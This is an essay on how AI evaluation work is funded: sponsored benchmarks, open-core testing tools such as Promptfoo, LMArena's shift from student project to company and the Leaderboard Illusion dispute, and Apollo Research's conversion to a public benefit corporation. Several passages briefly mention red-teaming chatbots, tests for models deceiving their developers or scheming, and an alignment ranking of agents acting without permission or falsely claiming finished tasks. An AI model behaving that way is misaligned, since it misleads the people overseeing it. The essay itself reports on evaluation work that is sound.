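The case for making AI developers pay for testing is strong. They create the need for it and profit from the models, so it seems unfair to leave the bill to charities and taxpayers. They can also easily afford it, since the $5 million that METR could use for an area of work is negligible to a company the size of Google or Microsoft. Refusing their money also limits METR's hiring, because it depends on donations and must compete with the salaries these companies offer.

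A sponsor may also improve the work it funds. Epoch valued OpenAI's technical advice on FrontierMath and argued that working with industry makes a benchmark more useful to the field.

The risk is that the sponsor will influence which tasks exist, who can see them and what the evaluator publishes. FrontierMath is a clear example of influence over who can see the tasks, and the delay in naming OpenAI is an example of influence over what is published. There is less evidence that sponsors influence which tasks exist. All three of OpenAI's projects on Epoch's list concern mathematics, an ability that companies like to advertise. A developer has less reason to commission a test that might delay a release, such as one for skill at designing biological weapons. However, one client's record at one organisation can't show how developers behave in general.

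A sponsor can also influence an evaluator without demanding anything. An evaluator that hopes for a second contract may soften a conclusion or avoid a sensitive subject. One LessWrong commenter defended the good intentions of someone at Epoch, and another replied that good intentions don't stop people from giving in to incentives.

Critics of FrontierMath disagreed about how strict the rules should be. One objected only to Epoch's concealment of OpenAI's funding and access to the solutions. Another wanted evaluators to disclose all funding from for-profit companies, give no company access to their benchmarks and sign no secrecy agreements about funding or access. FrontierMath would have needed OpenAI's agreement or another funder to go ahead on the stricter terms.

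Most of the trouble over FrontierMath came from what the contract gave OpenAI in return for its money. A developer could pay for a benchmark and let the evaluator own the problems, keep all the answers and name the sponsor from the first day. The developer would then have no more access than its competitors. A company that mainly wanted a credible public test would lose little by agreeing, but one that wanted a private supply of hard problems for its own research would probably refuse. Proposing these terms before work began could therefore help an evaluator learn what a sponsor wanted.

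## Companies that sell a paid version of a free tool

The company behind a free tool can also pay for its upkeep by selling users extras such as hosting and support. Software companies call this business model open core.

### How open core works

The free version usually covers what one person needs to run tests on their own computer. The company sells what an organisation needs once many people rely on the results: a hosted version, shared dashboards, continuous monitoring, control over who can see what, and support when the tool breaks.

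Paying customers often start as free users. A developer with no budget for a testing tool installs the free version in a few minutes and tests one chatbot. Colleagues copy the set-up. Soon the team wants all its results in one place, and the security department wants to control who can log in. The managers who want these extras probably have a budget for them.

Promptfoo, a tool for testing applications built on language models, has one free version and two paid ones. According to Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes*, the free Community version includes all the evaluation features, works with every supported model provider and runs on the user's own machines. The Enterprise version adds shared results, monitoring, single sign-on (one company login for many programs) and guaranteed levels of support. The On-Premise version runs entirely on the customer's computers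 and includes an assigned engineer. The company negotiates the price of both paid versions.

Promptfoo's free version allows 10,000 probes a month. A probe is one request to the system under test during red-teaming. Some attacks need a language model to write them and grade the replies, which Promptfoo also provides for free. A team that tries 20 attacks for each of 50 weaknesses would use 1,000 probes per scan, so it could scan its chatbot ten times a month for free. Daily scans would use 30,000 probes and require a paid plan. Evidently AI, another evaluation company, also charges by volume. It allows 10,000 rows of data a month for free and includes 100,000 in a plan that starts at $100 a month.

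Investors fund the free version because it brings in customers. A developer who already uses the tool at work needs much less persuading to buy the paid version than a stranger does. *Free Tier as Distribution Engine*, by the investment research firm Sacra, adds that Promptfoo can distribute local testing cheaply and charge for the heavy scanning, which costs it the most.

### How many users have to pay

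Suppose *N* organisations use a free tool, and each costs the company *f* a year in computing and support. A paying customer brings in *P* a year, of which the company keeps a fraction *m* after the costs of hosting, sales and support. If a maintainer costs *C* a year, the share of users who must pay is

*p* = (*C* + *fN*) / (*mPN*).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 20,000 organisations use the tool at a cost of $2 each, the maintainer costs $200,000, and the company keeps half of what customers pay. The prices can be real: Confident AI, the company behind the evaluation framework DeepEval, charges each organisation $200 a month for its Starter plan and $2,000 for its Team plan.

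| Plan | Price per year | Customers needed | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starter | $2,400 | 200 | 1% |
| Team | $24,000 | 20 | 0.1% |

With 100,000 free users instead of 20,000, the company would need about 333 Starter customers, or 0.33% of users. The share can't fall below *f*/(*mP*), about 0.17% here, because every new free user adds a little cost. If free users could run unlimited scans and cost $50 each, the company would need 1,000 Starter customers for the original 20,000 users, or 5%. A company can afford to give a tool to very many people only if each one costs it almost nothing, which explains Promptfoo's limit on probes.

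The revenue in the example pays for only one maintainer. A real company also needs people to build and sell the paid features, so it must find many more customers or raise money from investors while it looks for them.

### Promptfoo, from spare-time project to company

Ian Webster wrote Promptfoo on nights and weekends while leading a team that built AI products at Discord. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, he found that existing security scanners could not deal with the new ways these products failed, such as a chatbot promising a customer something it had no authority to give. Ecosyste.ms records show that the GitHub repository was created in April 2023 under a personal account.

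In 2024 Webster founded a company with Michael D'Angelo, who had been head of AI at the identity-checking firm Smile Identity. They raised $5 million from several individuals and a16z, the investment firm that later gave grants to benchmark teams. Insight Partners led an $18.4 million round in July 2025. The Next Web puts the total raised at about $23.4 million, while SiliconANGLE (2026) gives $23.6 million.

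Promptfoo's 2025 funding round valued it at about $85.5 million, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026). If that figure includes the new money, the round's investors bought about 22% of the company. To triple their money, they would have needed a valuation of about $257 million. Investors in young companies usually get such a return through a sale or a stock-market listing, so a sale was always likely.

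Free use of Promptfoo grew quickly. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo claimed that by March 2026 more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, 130,000 were active each month, and more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies had users. These are the company's own figures, but public data also show rapid growth. Ecosyste.ms recorded about 3,000 GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks, in May 2024 and about 22,000 in June 2026. Open issues rose from 68 to 318 over the same period.

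Far fewer companies were paying. In July 2025, Promptfoo reported that just over 30 Fortune 500 companies were running its enterprise platform. More may have signed up by March 2026, but many of the 125 were probably using only the free version.

Promptfoo had 23 employees when it was sold. At a hypothetical $200,000 each, they would cost $4.6 million a year. Thirty large customers paying a hypothetical $50,000 each would bring in $1.5 million, about a third of that. Smaller customers would have added revenue, but investors were probably still paying for much of the free tool.

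### What OpenAI and the founders promised

OpenAI announced on 9 March 2026 that it had agreed to buy Promptfoo. It did not disclose the price, so outsiders can't tell whether Promptfoo's investors got the return they wanted. OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, while continuing to develop the open-source project (OpenAI, 2026).

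According to The Next Web, OpenAI publicly promised to keep Promptfoo open source under its current licence and to continue supporting existing customers. Webster and D'Angelo committed more broadly to maintaining the free tool for testing "any AI model or application" and to continuing to support a diverse range of model providers. None of the announcements specified how long these promises would last or how many staff would work on the free version.

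The promises matter because the MIT licence protects only the versions Promptfoo has already published. OpenAI can't take those back, but it could release later ones under different terms, or keep the licence and assign hardly anyone to the work.

### What happened after the sale

Promptfoo's deal with OpenAI appears to have closed within a week. In a notice dated 16 March on a copy of its project page, Promptfoo announced that it had joined OpenAI. The project still uses the MIT licence, and Promptfoo still offers its paid plans.

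Promptfoo has continued to release new versions since OpenAI bought it. Version 0.121.13 came out on 28 May, by which time Promptfoo had published 411 versions in about three years. The team has also kept up with OpenAI's competitors. Promptfoo supports Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released after the sale, and warns users about a confusing error they may get when they request one of Anthropic's Mythos models without permission.

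It is less clear how much outsiders have contributed. The Next Web counted more than 248 contributors in March, and Ecosyste.ms later counted 298 people who had changed the code. The two counts may use different methods, and neither separates outsiders from staff, who now work for OpenAI. Promptfoo still welcomes contributions. In June its repository still had a donation link to the personal account where the project began, presumably left over from when it was a spare-time project.

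OpenAI has therefore kept the promises that outsiders can check so far, but the May release came less than three months after the announcement. A decline in upkeep could take much longer to appear, especially while the people who built the tool still work there.

### OpenAI closes its own Evals service

OpenAI gained another reason to maintain Promptfoo on 3 June 2026, when it told developers that it was winding down Evals, its hosted service for testing models and prompts, and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement. Under the timetable in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing evaluations became read-only on 31 October, and the service was due to shut down on 30 November.

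Developers using Evals managed their tests and results in a dashboard on OpenAI's platform. According to OpenAI's *Evaluate external models*, they could also test other companies' models there, in some cases without a separate account key. Promptfoo users instead keep each test in a configuration file, which they can store beside their application's code and run on their own machines.

OpenAI's guide (2026) describes how to rebuild a test by hand. The developer copies the prompts, test cases, model settings and scoring rules into a Promptfoo file, runs the test again and checks the results. OpenAI warns that scores based on the similarity of two texts may change, and that developers should check any grader that uses a language model before relying on it. A team that has tracked one chatbot for a year could therefore see its scores jump when it switches tools, even if the chatbot has not changed.

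OpenAI's hosted Evals service is separate from the open repository of the same name, which OpenAI published on GitHub alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI's shutdown notice covers the hosted service's dashboard, API and graders. Users of that service have to leave by the date OpenAI chose, while anyone can keep a copy of the repository and run it for as long as they can make it work.

Developers who move to Promptfoo get a tool that works without OpenAI's platform, but OpenAI owns that tool as well.

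### Langfuse, DeepEval and Phoenix

In January 2026, the database company ClickHouse bought Langfuse, a tool that records what an AI application does and helps developers evaluate it. ClickHouse sells data storage, so it has much less at stake than OpenAI in which model scores best.

The free version of Langfuse still includes all the core features under the MIT licence, according to its *Pricing* page. It also includes single sign-on, which Promptfoo reserves for paying customers. An older copy of the *Pricing* page shows that Langfuse used to sell Enterprise features, such as audit logs and rules for deleting old data, at a negotiated price. But it now bundles them with ClickHouse's plans and charges for Langfuse on top of the customer's ClickHouse contract. A customer that wants only the audit logs may therefore have to buy a database service too.

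Development has continued since the sale. In October 2026 Langfuse added a way to share model credentials across projects, followed by limits on what each project's access keys can do. The limits are a security feature that a company could easily have charged for, but Langfuse didn't specify in its announcement which plans include them.

DeepEval has stayed with the company that created it. Confident AI, which went through the start-up programme Y Combinator, publishes the framework under the Apache licence and sells a separate hosted platform. The platform has a permanent free plan as well as the two paid plans used in the worked example. The DeepEval project credits outside contributors with opening issues, reviewing changes, writing documentation and merging code in 2026. However, Confident AI has no large owner, so it relies on money from customers and investors to pay the maintainers.

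Arize AI's Phoenix also lets developers record and evaluate what their applications do, but its licence gives them fewer rights. Arize, which raised $70 million from investors in February 2025, released Phoenix under the Elastic License 2.0, which is source-available but not open source. Anyone can read, use, change and share the code, but they can't sell it as a hosted service or bypass features that require a licence key.

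A company chooses such a licence to protect its hosting income. If Phoenix used the MIT licence, a large cloud provider could offer a hosted version at a lower price without paying Arize anything. The free rider in this case would be a competitor, which would get the customers while Arize continued to pay the maintainers.

The Business Source License, another common source-available licence, restricts commercial use of each version for a set period of up to four years, after which that version becomes open source. This gives the company time to earn money from new work, but outsiders who want full rights have to use old code, which may not support the newest models.

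A researcher who runs Phoenix on a laptop will hardly notice the restriction. It matters if Arize raises its prices or closes its hosted service, because no other company could offer a hosted version without Arize's permission. Another company could offer hosted versions of Promptfoo, Langfuse or DeepEval using their free code.

| Tool | Licence of the free version | Who has paid for it | What users get free |
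|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | MIT | Venture investors, then OpenAI from 2026 | Local testing and up to 10,000 probes a month |
| Langfuse | MIT | Start-up investors, then ClickHouse from 2026 | All core features, including single sign-on |
| DeepEval | Apache | Confident AI's customers and investors | The framework and a limited hosted plan |
| Phoenix | Elastic 2.0 (source-available) | Arize's customers and investors | Use on their own machines, but no right to sell hosting |

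### What free users gain

Open core can pay for a much larger team than grants usually do. Promptfoo had 23 employees, some of whom worked on sales and paid features, while six people, most of them part-time, were due to maintain Inspect Evals in late 2025. Promptfoo could also offer permanent jobs, while Inspect Evals was raising money three months at a time.

Paid staff also do work that volunteers tend to avoid. Promptfoo's *Release Notes* list many such improvements from the second half of 2025, including the ability to pause and resume a long evaluation, load test cases from an Excel file and move around a table of results with the keyboard. Promptfoo also claimed that one change made tests written in Python 10 to 100 times faster. Such changes would add little to a research paper, but they save users time.

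This business model also brings testing to people who wouldn't look for a research tool. A bank's software team may not know what AISI is, but it has to show its security department that a new chatbot won't leak account details. If even a tenth of Promptfoo's 130,000 monthly users run red-team tests, 13,000 people a month are looking for faults in AI products.

Competition helps keep the basic features free. Sacra's *Garak Pressures Promptfoo's Free Tier* argues that developers now expect basic scanning at no cost because NVIDIA gives garak away, so Promptfoo has to charge for dashboards, team features and monitoring instead. If Promptfoo charged for its basic scanner, many users could switch to garak or Microsoft's PyRIT. They would have to rebuild some of their tests, but the risk of losing them is still enough to discourage Promptfoo from charging.

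### What they may lose

The company still has to reserve some features for paying customers, and some of those would be useful to any tester. In July 2025 Promptfoo gave Enterprise customers a way to regrade an old red-team scan after changing the scoring rules. Without this feature, a tester has to run the attacks again, which takes time and uses up probes. The target may also answer differently on the second run, so the tester can't be sure how much of the change in the score comes from the new rules.

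Customers also influence which tests get written. In 2025 and early 2026, Promptfoo added tests for telecommunications companies, for chatbots that recommend unapproved uses of medicines, and for systems that collect children's data without their parents' consent. These tests address real harms that could also get a paying customer sued. A test of whether a model would deceive its own developers matters a great deal to AISI or Apollo Research, but it's harder to sell to a telecommunications company. Open core is therefore a better way to fund testing of AI products than research on dangerous abilities.

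Dependence on a buyer is harder to avoid because venture investors usually need to sell their shares eventually. Free users and outside contributors have no say in who the buyer is. OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, which many people were using to compare OpenAI's models with those of Anthropic and Google. Promptfoo also lists Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, among its users.

Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* predicts that companies using several developers' models may come to see Promptfoo as biased towards OpenAI and choose a neutral supplier, even though the tool still works with all those models. This is an analyst's forecast, and Sacra gives no example of a customer leaving. The worry is reasonable because a purchasing department can see who owns a tool more easily than it can check whether the tool treats every model fairly.

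The open code partly addresses this concern, because a sceptical user can read the scoring rules and run the same test with another tool. The attacks that rely on Promptfoo's own computing service are harder to check, because the user sees the results but not everything that produced them. If OpenAI withdrew that service, a copy of the code would not replace it.

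## Research projects and nonprofits that become companies

Ian Webster wrote Promptfoo in his own time, so few other people had a claim on it when he founded a company to develop it. Turning a university project or a charity into a company is harder because donors, students and volunteers have already provided much of what the company needs, and some of them expected their work to stay public.

### What the founders have to settle

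Open-source code causes the least trouble because its licence already lets the new company use it. The licence doesn't cover unpublished code, and it usually doesn't cover the project's name, web address or collected data. The university, the charity or individual members may own those, and the company needs an agreement with each owner.

A US charity has to use its assets for its charitable purpose, so it can't simply give them to a company its founders own. It can sell them at a fair price and spend the money on its mission. But people who run the charity and also own shares in the company gain from a low price, so an outside valuation is useful.

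The founders also decide what stays free and who sits on the board. Some form a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The directors may turn down a profitable plan that would harm that purpose, but they don't have to put the purpose first.

### Chatbot Arena, from student project to company

LMArena says its leaderboard began with a handful of PhD students and undergraduates at UC Berkeley. They launched it in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better one. The site had collected more than 800,000 votes on over 90 models by 2024, according to LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran it with a Berkeley laboratory.

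Chatbot Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports players. Each model *i* has a strength πᵢ, and the chance that it beats model *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

The method accounts for the strength of each model's opponents, so it can rank two models that were never compared directly. On the site's published scale, a model with a 17-point lead over another wins about 52% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%.

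Donors supported all this work by giving LMSYS money, cloud computing and model access, which LMSYS said came with "no strings attached". The early supporters included a16z and Google's data science platform Kaggle, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025). Google was therefore helping to fund a ranking that included its own models before the project had anything to sell.

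LMSYS incorporated as a nonprofit in September 2024, 16 months after Chatbot Arena launched, to support early-stage research and open-source projects. It now lists Chatbot Arena as "graduated" but doesn't explain who owned the name and the votes or whether the company paid for them. The nonprofit may have had little to sell, since the project was older than it was. Still, the people who gave money and votes can't tell from the listing whether anyone received a fair price.

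LMArena's founders announced their company, Arena Intelligence Inc., on 17 April 2025. Some of them had recently graduated and wanted to keep working on the site. They had no investors yet and hadn't settled on a business model, but promised that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider". A month later LMArena announced $100 million in seed funding. EleutherAI's Stella Biderman had turned down the same amount to keep her institute a charity.

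| Round | Amount | Lead investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | a16z and UC Investments | $600 million |
| January 2026 | $150 million | Felicis and UC Investments | $1.7 billion |
| October 2026 | $200 million | Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures | $3.1 billion |

The seed valuation comes from Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*. LMArena (2026) announced the January figures, and CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise* and Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* reported the same amounts. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) gives the October round's amount, lead investors and valuation.

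UC Investments manages money for the University of California, where the project began. The university may therefore profit from its students' work, but through a new investment in the company. The $150 million bought about 9% of the company.

### What LMArena sells and what stays open

LMArena launched its first paid product, AI Evaluations, in September 2025. A customer gets a detailed analysis of how people judged its model, a sample of the votes behind it, and a guaranteed delivery date. The company names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the AI developers it works with, and also sells to businesses that use AI. Nonprofits can negotiate a lower price, according to TestingCatalog's *LMArena launches AI Evaluations for enterprises and teams*. Sacra reports that the price depends partly on the number of battles, LMArena's term for comparisons between two models.

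LMArena's sales have grown very quickly, though the figures it has given are not audited sales for a full year. In December 2025 it put its "annualized consumption run rate", which scales recent use of the service up to a full year, above $30 million. By October 2026 it claimed more than $100 million in annualized revenue.

Anyone can still use the site and read the leaderboard for free, but less of the project is open than before. In 2024 LMSYS published the code for the whole platform, including the website, so that anyone could run a copy. It also promised to release 20% of the votes from time to time, along with the questions and answers. LMArena (2025) commits in its leaderboard policy to open code only for evaluating and ranking models, and to releasing "a fraction" of the data.

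That fraction looks small. In its January 2026 funding announcement, LMArena counted 50 million votes since the previous May and 145,000 battles released openly, or about 0.3%. Under the old 20% rule, it would have released 10 million. LMArena publishes data in batches, so more may follow, and the 50 million include votes on images and video.

The 145,000 battles LMArena released allow only a rough audit of the leaderboard, although LMArena maintains that anyone can audit it with the released data. If the battles all belonged to one leaderboard and covered 400 models equally, about the number LMArena had evaluated in that period, each model would have about 725 battles. That is enough to estimate a model's score to within roughly 25 points either way. An outsider could notice a model ranked far too high or too low but couldn't check the order of the top five.

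### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

In April 2025, the month the founders announced the company, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused Chatbot Arena of favouring a few large developers. The researchers combined records of two million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Eight of the 13 researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own language models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they had started investigating after one of Cohere's open models seemed to appear in too few battles.

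Singh and colleagues' most serious charge was that a developer could privately test several versions of an unreleased model under code names, see how each one scored, and release only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. They found none from academic laboratories.

Choosing the best of several scores raises the result even if every version is equally good. Suppose a developer enters *N* identical copies of a model whose true score is *μ*, and random variation in the votes gives each measured score a standard error of *σ*. The best copy will on average score

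E[best] = *μ* + *c*·*σ*,

where *c* grows slowly with *N*. It is about 0.6 for two copies, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. With a standard error of 10 points, a developer with 27 copies would gain about 20 points by luck alone.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site. They first entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

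They also found that the site's data went mostly to large companies. Developers who run their own models receive every question visitors ask those models, which helps them train the next one. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. The gap arose partly because the site showed some models much more often than others. A Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka.

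To measure how much the data helped, the researchers trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Chatbot Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, and used GPT-4o to compare that version's answers with those of a Meta model.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins against the Meta model | Score on MMLU |
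|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled as the model became better at the kind of question people ask on Chatbot Arena, but its score on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU fell slightly.

Singh and colleagues' last complaint was that 205 of the site's 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site had officially retired only 47. This affected 80% of proprietary models and almost 90% of open ones. A model that drops out keeps a score based on old questions. If visitors later ask more about programming, a dropped model that was good at programming gets no credit for it, and the scores of the models it was compared with can be distorted too.

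### LMArena's reply

LMArena disputed most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Its best argument was that private testing gives only a small advantage. It calculated that a developer that tried 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would gain only about 11 points, and that the gain would shrink as new votes came in after release. This is consistent with the formula above if the standard error is about 5 points, which is reasonable for that many votes.

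The researchers' simulation had produced much larger gains. The preprint gives about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena correctly objected that these numbers depended on how much the researchers had assumed the versions would differ. To gain 50 points from 20 versions, the scores would need a spread of about 27 points. That is far more than chance would cause after a few thousand votes, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the versions.

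A developer that can test 27 versions on real visitors will find the one they like best, which gives it an advantage over a university with a single entry. Extra votes remove the luck from the winner's score but not this advantage. LMArena argued that helping developers find their best model is a good thing, but the version visitors prefer may not be the one a developer sells. Meta's entry for Llama 4 was a special version designed to please human judges, and LMArena complained in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer.

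LMArena correctly pointed out that the two identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores could be due to chance. Even so, this supports the researchers' point, because a developer allowed to choose which score to publish will publish the higher one.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the site had kept its rules secret. In its 2024 policy, LMSYS openly allowed private tests, after which it would give the developer the result and remove the model. It didn't mention that a developer could test many versions at once. LMArena said any developer could do so if the site had room, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. A small laboratory that relied on the written policy could still have missed this option.

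The dispute over data was partly about definitions. LMArena said the researchers had put the share of open models at 8.8% when it was actually 40.9%. But the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the researchers' figure for models with open weights brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's. On either count, Google and OpenAI received about as much data as all the open models combined. LMArena said the number of battles was unequal because it shows the best models more often, since visitors prefer them.

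LMArena had a stronger argument about the training experiment, which used ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions graded by an AI judge, instead of live votes. ArenaHard's rankings usually match the main site's very closely, so the experiment is good evidence that the data helps, but the doubled win rate might not carry over to the leaderboard.

LMArena changed some of its rules. By September 2025 it was publishing a list of retired models, keeping a log of changes to its methods, and marking a score as preliminary if the votes were cast before the model's release. It also stated that developers could test several versions. It didn't adopt the researchers' main proposals to publish every private score and limit each developer to perhaps three versions at a time. The version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, keeps the main findings but no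 longer names Meta, Google or OpenAI in its summary.

### Problems old and new

The company didn't cause the problems Singh and colleagues found. Nearly all their evidence dates from when students and researchers ran the site on donations, and LMArena had nothing to sell until five months after the preprint appeared. A nonprofit leaderboard also needs the newest models and depends on the goodwill of the companies that supply them. Singh and colleagues thought some of the problems had built up through concessions to large providers.

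LMArena now sells evaluations to companies it ranks, which gives it new reasons to make such concessions. The main worry is choices that look technical, such as how often to show a model, when to retire it and how many private versions to allow, because each can help a large customer without changing any votes. There is no evidence that anyone has bought a better position.

LMArena can now sell the votes. When donors funded the site, releasing 20% of them had little downside and attracted researchers. Now a large free release could give customers some of what they would otherwise pay for. LMSYS had already given a good reason for withholding most of the data, which was to stop developers from training on the test, so outsiders can't easily tell whether LMArena is withholding data to protect the leaderboard or its income.

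The conflict became more relevant to safety in October 2026, when the company, by then called Arena, added an alignment ranking that covers faults such as acting without permission and falsely claiming to have finished a task. According to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, several OpenAI models led the preliminary table, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. OpenAI is one of Arena's named clients. Its models may well deserve the lead, but readers would have more reason to believe that if Arena released enough data for others to repeat the calculation.

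### Apollo Research sells its work to itself

Apollo Research was much more open about how it moved its assets. Since 2023 it had tested AI models for scheming as a nonprofit project under a fiscal sponsor. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (Apollo Research, 2026). It said demand for its research and tests was growing fast and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It also expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

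An outside firm valued the intellectual property that the company wanted, and the company bought it from the nonprofit at that price. Apollo has not published the price or a list of what the company bought. The nonprofit's future was still undecided, but Apollo said the nonprofit's remaining money would go towards the same mission, for example by supporting other people who work on evaluations. Apollo had told its philanthropic funders from the start that it might become a company, so they could take that into account before giving.

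The investment firm 50Y led the seed round. The other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said it chose investors who supported its mission, and that they offered more money than it wanted to take.

To protect the mission, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress. The board had three seats at the time of the announcement, so he held a third of the votes. If it grows to five seats, his share will fall to a fifth. Mission directors will hold a third of the votes again only when a second one takes the sixth seat.

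Mission directors can therefore raise objections and ask for information, but the other directors can outvote them. Apollo didn't mention a veto or say who appoints mission directors. If investors can replace a mission director who causes trouble, the seat offers little protection. Apollo said it was still working on other safeguards.

Four months later, Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reported that the new company sells Watcher, a product that monitors AI coding agents for organisations that use them, and still tests models for leading AI developers. The company also publishes research papers and policy reports, and plans to publish analyses of how agents behave in real use. It made no similar promise to release Watcher's code.

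Donors still pay for some of Apollo's governance work and research. Donations suit work that customers are unlikely to buy, such as advising governments on how people might lose control of AI. The monitoring work is harder to divide between donors and customers, because Apollo's research and product groups "feed into each other". The AI Safety Fund announced its grant for Apollo's scheming monitors only a month before the conversion. If a donor pays for a new method, every company can use what Apollo publishes, but any part kept inside Watcher belongs to Apollo's shareholders.

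### Luthien and the wait for grants

Luthien, a smaller organisation, followed Apollo's example for more urgent reasons. Its founders wanted to sell products for AI coding agents and complained that grant cycles moved more slowly than that market. They were still waiting for the US tax authority to approve Luthien's charitable status. Meanwhile, they had joined Seldon Lab, a start-up programme that ran in San Francisco from January to April 2026 and accepted only for-profit companies.

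At its usual pace, Coefficient Giving could have taken as long to make a single grant as the whole programme lasted. Investors can decide faster and can pay for sales staff and product design, which a research grant might not cover. The case for taking investment is weaker for an organisation that only wants to maintain a public tool, since it would have nothing to offer investors.

Luthien's founders had assigned their work directly to the new company, so it didn't need to buy any intellectual property from its nonprofit. Luthien discussed existing grants with each funder separately. Its charter allows for a mission director elected by an outside body, but the company has put off filling the position and set no deadline.

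For now, the founders are the main safeguard of Luthien's mission. Their shares carry seven times the usual number of votes, so if all other shares carry one vote each, the founders will keep a voting majority as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. This stops investors from forcing a change of mission, but nobody can stop the founders from making one. Luthien incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting a PBC's public purpose, so a former donor without shares cannot sue on those grounds.

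### Who gains from the move

Investors can provide far more money than donors usually offer. LMArena raised $450 million in 18 months, nine times the total donations Epoch AI lists over more than four years. The money also helped LMArena rebuild its public site and add rankings for search, images and video. LMArena reported more than five million monthly users by January 2026. A few students could hardly have run a service that large, and several of them had graduated and might otherwise have left.

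Much of the value still comes from people who aren't paid. Sacra notes that Mercor charges AI developers $60 to $200 an hour for expert judges, while LMArena's voters work for nothing. The voters do get free use of expensive models, and many probably consider that fair. But people who voted in 2023 to help a university project couldn't have known that their votes would help build a company worth $3.1 billion.

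An open licence protects these volunteers less than it protects people who write code. Anyone can still copy Chatbot Arena's ranking software and start a rival site, but it would begin with no visitors and no votes. Developers would have little reason to enter their models on a site without visitors, and few people would visit without those models. The right to copy the code is much more useful for a tool such as Inspect, which works equally well however many people use it.

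Buying assets at an independent valuation, as Apollo did, treats donors much better than leaving the terms unexplained, but it can still leave a charity with a small share of what its work eventually earns. Suppose a nonprofit sells its software for $1 million to a company that is later worth $100 million. If it had taken 5% of the shares instead, and later funding rounds had halved that stake, its shares would be worth $2.5 million. But most start-ups never become that valuable, and the shares would be worth nothing if the company failed, so cash is safer for a charity that wants to keep funding research.

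The sale price also leaves out the staff's experience and the trust of AI developers, which Apollo built up partly with donated money. A charity can't sell its employees' experience, and they are free to leave for any company, as many of EleutherAI's members did. Donors who want a lasting public benefit can ask the organisation to publish its code, data and results during the grant. The public would then have that work even if the organisation later became a company.

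## How funding changes who contributes and what is published

A grant's conditions can keep code and data public, but the money also changes who does the work and how they spend their time. Researchers have studied this mainly in ordinary open-source software, where public records of contributions go back many years. Their results can look contradictory, partly because "funding" covers everything from a $5 monthly tip to an engineer's salary.

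### Displacing unpaid work or supporting it

Payment can displace work that people would have done for nothing, an effect economists call crowding out. Someone who writes software for pleasure may start to see it as a badly paid job once they are paid a little for it. Other volunteers may lose interest when a colleague gets a salary for work they do for free.

Paying maintainers can also make volunteering more worthwhile. A volunteer's pull request can't be merged until a maintainer reviews it, and few people review code unpaid. If a paid maintainer replies within days, volunteers see their work merged and have more reason to come back.

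A grant can add paid work to a project while displacing unpaid work, so the project's net gain is the paid hours added minus the unpaid hours lost. Suppose ten volunteers each give eight hours a month, and a grant buys 40 hours a month of a maintainer's time. If two volunteers leave, the project loses 16 hours and still gains 24 overall. If six leave, it loses 48 and has eight fewer hours than before the grant. But when finished contributions are waiting in a queue, as Arcadia Impact expected at Inspect Evals, an hour of reviewing may be more useful than another hour of writing code.

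### What small donations achieve

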